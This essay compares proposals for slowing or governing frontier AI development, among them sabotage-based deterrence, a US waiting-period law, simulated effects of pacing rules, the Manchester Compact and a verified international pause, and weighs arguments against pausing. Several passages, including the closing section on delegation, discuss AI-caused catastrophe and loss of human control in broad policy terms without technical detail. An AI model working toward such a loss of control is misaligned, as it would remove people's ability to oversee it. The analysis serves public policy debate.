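In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggest a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

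Sabotage requires neither inspectors nor trust, but states would still have to detect a dangerous project and roughly agree on what counts as one. AI improves gradually, so there may be no obvious moment to strike, and the missile gap shows how badly a government can misjudge its rival. A strike on a data centre could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Plan A uses a similar threat, but the parties consent to it beforehand and can carry it out without bombing anyone's territory.

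*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts with US law. Its principles include risk assessments, outside testing, a waiting period, evaluators who work inside the companies, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can be stricter, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

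Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to test a proposed 60-day wait before using a new AI model for AI research. The wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, compared with the year or two Amodei had hoped pacing might gain. The delay was short because research continued with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Anthropic's own 14-day wait produced a 37-day delay in the same model of AI progress. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), interpreted the shorter wait as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up.

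Such a rule could even backfire if it bound only one country. Gan simulated a similar rule that made the leader's researchers use models from some months earlier. When there was no rival, the rule cut the chance that the leader's programme would cause a catastrophe from 75% to 68%, but when a follower was racing the leader, it raised the global risk of catastrophe from 80% to 87%. This happened because the rule slowed the leader late in the process, when AI was most dangerous, which gave a less careful follower time to catch up. Other domestic rules did better. For example, the global risk fell to 41% when the leader put 5% of its computing power into capability research and 25% into safety throughout.

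Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is broader and looser. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on in 2027. Under these, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

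| Design | Limit | Detection | Response to a breach | Gain from taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | A pause from 2035 to 2040 | Chip counts, audits, open research | Restart, and destroy new chips | Time for safety work without losing ground |
| Deterrence by sabotage | None agreed in advance | Spying | Cyberattacks or strikes | Not being attacked |
| Amodei's US law | A waiting period and other limits on American developers | Auditors, and evaluators inside companies | The government blocks risky training | No American rival gains by skipping the rules |
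| Manchester Compact | No limit on speed | Independent checks, incident reports | None announced | Common standards and British technical help |

Only Plan A includes all four elements of an agreement between rival states, and it also requires the most of those states. The compact would be easier to sign and could build the habits and expertise needed for inspection, but by itself it gives a state no reason to slow down.

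### The case against slowing down

Critics of a moratorium often assume that only one side would stop. The American Enterprise Institute, quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that a unilateral American halt would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. This strong argument against stopping alone gives little reason to reject a verified mutual pause.

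A mutual pause would also delay benefits such as new medicines. If advanced AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year, a five-year pause would mean 25 million deaths that could have been prevented. In a world of 8 billion people, a pause would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by about 0.3 percentage points to save as many lives on average. Someone who thinks the danger is real but small could reasonably doubt that a pause would lower it that much, particularly if safety researchers need more capable models to make progress.

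Development could also be much faster after the pause, because chips would have piled up. In Gan's simulation, a stretch of development that takes 18 months at full speed takes 3.6 months after a three-year pause. The pause still makes that stretch safer, but only because Gan assumes that safety research progresses steadily during the pause.

Enforcing a slowdown gives power to whoever does the enforcing, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that Plan A's rules for chips are fairly ordinary. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. The post compares these rules to how governments have long regulated everyday foods.

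The comparison is fair as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre. If that changed, enforcement would become more invasive, as Toner warns, and might have to restrict what researchers study and publish. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they expect fewer than on the present course. Plan A's kill switches are also risky. Once a country's hospitals and banks depended on the data centres, a rival government could threaten to use the switches in an unrelated dispute.

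### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The US government has favoured voluntary measures at home, such as the White House Accord, and has combined competition with limited cooperation abroad. Amodei notes that during a Chinese state visit to the United States in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help stop either country from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

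China signed the Bletchley Park declaration, and in 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Neither step commits China to a limit that others could verify. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, lists obstacles to Burnham's compact, including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

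American advocates of pacing disagree about how much depends on China. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and said authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. A week later, he said he would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). The two statements are compatible if he thinks such a pause isn't achievable yet.

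In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a domestic slowdown can't be enough. He would have the United States pause first to show that it was serious, negotiate, and resume as slowly as it safely could if China refused. Gan's results suggest that the United States could pause briefly without losing its lead, since a halted leader stays ahead for up to 12 months. But Anthropic argues that democracies must keep their lead in AI, and if the Chinese government takes this as American policy, it may doubt that a pause is meant to benefit both sides.

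### What an agreement would leave alone

Even a perfectly enforced pause would apply only to developing more capable systems. People would keep the open-weight models they had downloaded, and countries outside the agreement could continue catching up. Models already in use would remain dangerous, though Gan expects safety research to reduce that danger over time.

The largest gap in these proposals is that users could keep delegating decisions to AI. Scher and colleagues would preserve access to current AI, and Plan A would pause when AI was already as good as top human experts. Companies would have five years to hand their decisions to such systems, and the same competitive reasons to do so as before. A pause might speed this up. If computing power kept doubling every six months and customers kept their share of it, they would have 64 times as much after three years. The pause would make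 the indirect route to a loss of control less likely, but people would move further along the direct route in the meantime.

The methods that could make a pause work are poorly suited to limiting how much people delegate to AI. Inspectors can count chips in a few hundred large buildings, but they have no way to track how many decisions millions of firms and offices have handed to AI. One small precedent for a limit on delegation is the November 2024 agreement between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers a single decision by two governments, and neither can check that the other is complying.
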